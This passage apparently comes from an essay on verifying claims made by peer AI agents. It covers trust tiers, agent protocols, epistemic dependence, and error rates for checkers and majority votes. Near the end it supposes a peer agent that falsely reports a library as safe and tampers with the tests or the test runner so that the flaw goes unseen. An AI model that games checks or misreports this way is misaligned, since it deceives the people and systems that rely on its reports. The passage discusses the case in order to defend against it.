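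Hu and Rong compare six grounds for trusting an agent: credentials from others, its own description of itself, cryptographic proof, a bond, reputation, and technical limits on what it can do. They conclude that none is enough alone and propose four tiers.

| Tier | Kind of action | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public queries and drafts | Self-descriptions, available credentials and read-only access |
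| T1 | Small, reversible payments or changes | Signed requests, lasting receipts and small refundable bonds |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Attestation, proofs or agreement among several validators, with bonds matched to the worst loss |
| T3 | Critical or life-critical actions | Redundant agents or several approvals, human oversight and limits that no agent can override |

At T2, reputation can help rank the candidates but can't replace proof. Hu and Rong would also use it to decide which outputs get extra checks. Technical limits reduce L in the checking condition, though they don't establish any claim. For example, if no agent can delete the backups without a person's approval, a false claim that deletion is safe does much less harm.

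Existing protocols supply only some of this. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol relies largely on each agent's description of itself and on whatever controls its users add. The Agent Payments Protocol attaches a signed mandate to each purchase, which shows that the user authorised the purchase but not that the agent's reasons for buying were sound.

Hu and Rong support their comparison with argument, and *AgentReputation* illustrates its design with an invented scenario, but neither paper reports a test of its design. Zheng and colleagues tested one component of theirs, a controller that chooses checks based on the age and condition of the data. With a target of at most 5% unsafe actions, the controller allowed 1.9% and passed 31% of cases to a human. When they left one of two kinds of fault out of its preparation, the unsafe rate on that fault rose to 16% or 26%, depending on which was left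 out. Their experiments didn't include bonds.

### Does every check rest on trust?

A sceptic could object that the orchestrator has only moved its trust to a test runner, a proof checker or a chip manufacturer, none of which it has fully verified.

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) makes the classic case that people can't escape this kind of reliance. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. A layperson can check one expert by asking others, but Hardwig says this only extends and refines the reliance. He also argues that a sound chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

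Checking can still be useful, even though Hardwig is right that no check removes trust altogether. He observes that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems fishy. This is close to the checking condition, since an important claim has a large L and a fishy one has a low p.

Hardwig also claims that good reasons to trust an expert aren't evidence for what the expert says. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that we depend on experts but rejects this claim. Bayes' rule supports Almassi, because a reliable peer's report changes the odds that its claim is true. But a chain of reports still has to end in evidence, and a good record doesn't establish that the current chain does.

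A check adds more when the checker fails for different reasons than the peer. Suppose 5% of a peer's claims are false and a checker misses one false claim in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the peer's errors, only 0.5% of the peer's claims are both false and approved. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the peer, it could approve all of the false claims.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how shared bad evidence affects a majority vote of nine agents. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but 80% of the time in the one case in ten where the agents share bad evidence. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of all cases. A checker that decided every case, and was wrong 2% of the time whether or not the voters shared bad evidence, would reduce this to 2%. A checker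 that was equally accurate in ordinary cases, but always wrong when the voters shared bad evidence, would be wrong in 11.80% of all cases, slightly more than the vote alone.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni's calculation, which involved no live agents, also gives a reason not to check only when peers disagree. If bad evidence misleads each voter 90% of the time, about a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong. When only 24% of cases can be checked, checking close votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, while checking cases at random leaves 9.41%. The best rule, checking unanimous verdicts first, leaves 6.73%.

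A peer that falsely reports that the library is safe can make the tests miss the flaw if it wrote them or can tamper with the test runner. The orchestrator should therefore choose the tests itself and run them where the peer has no access.
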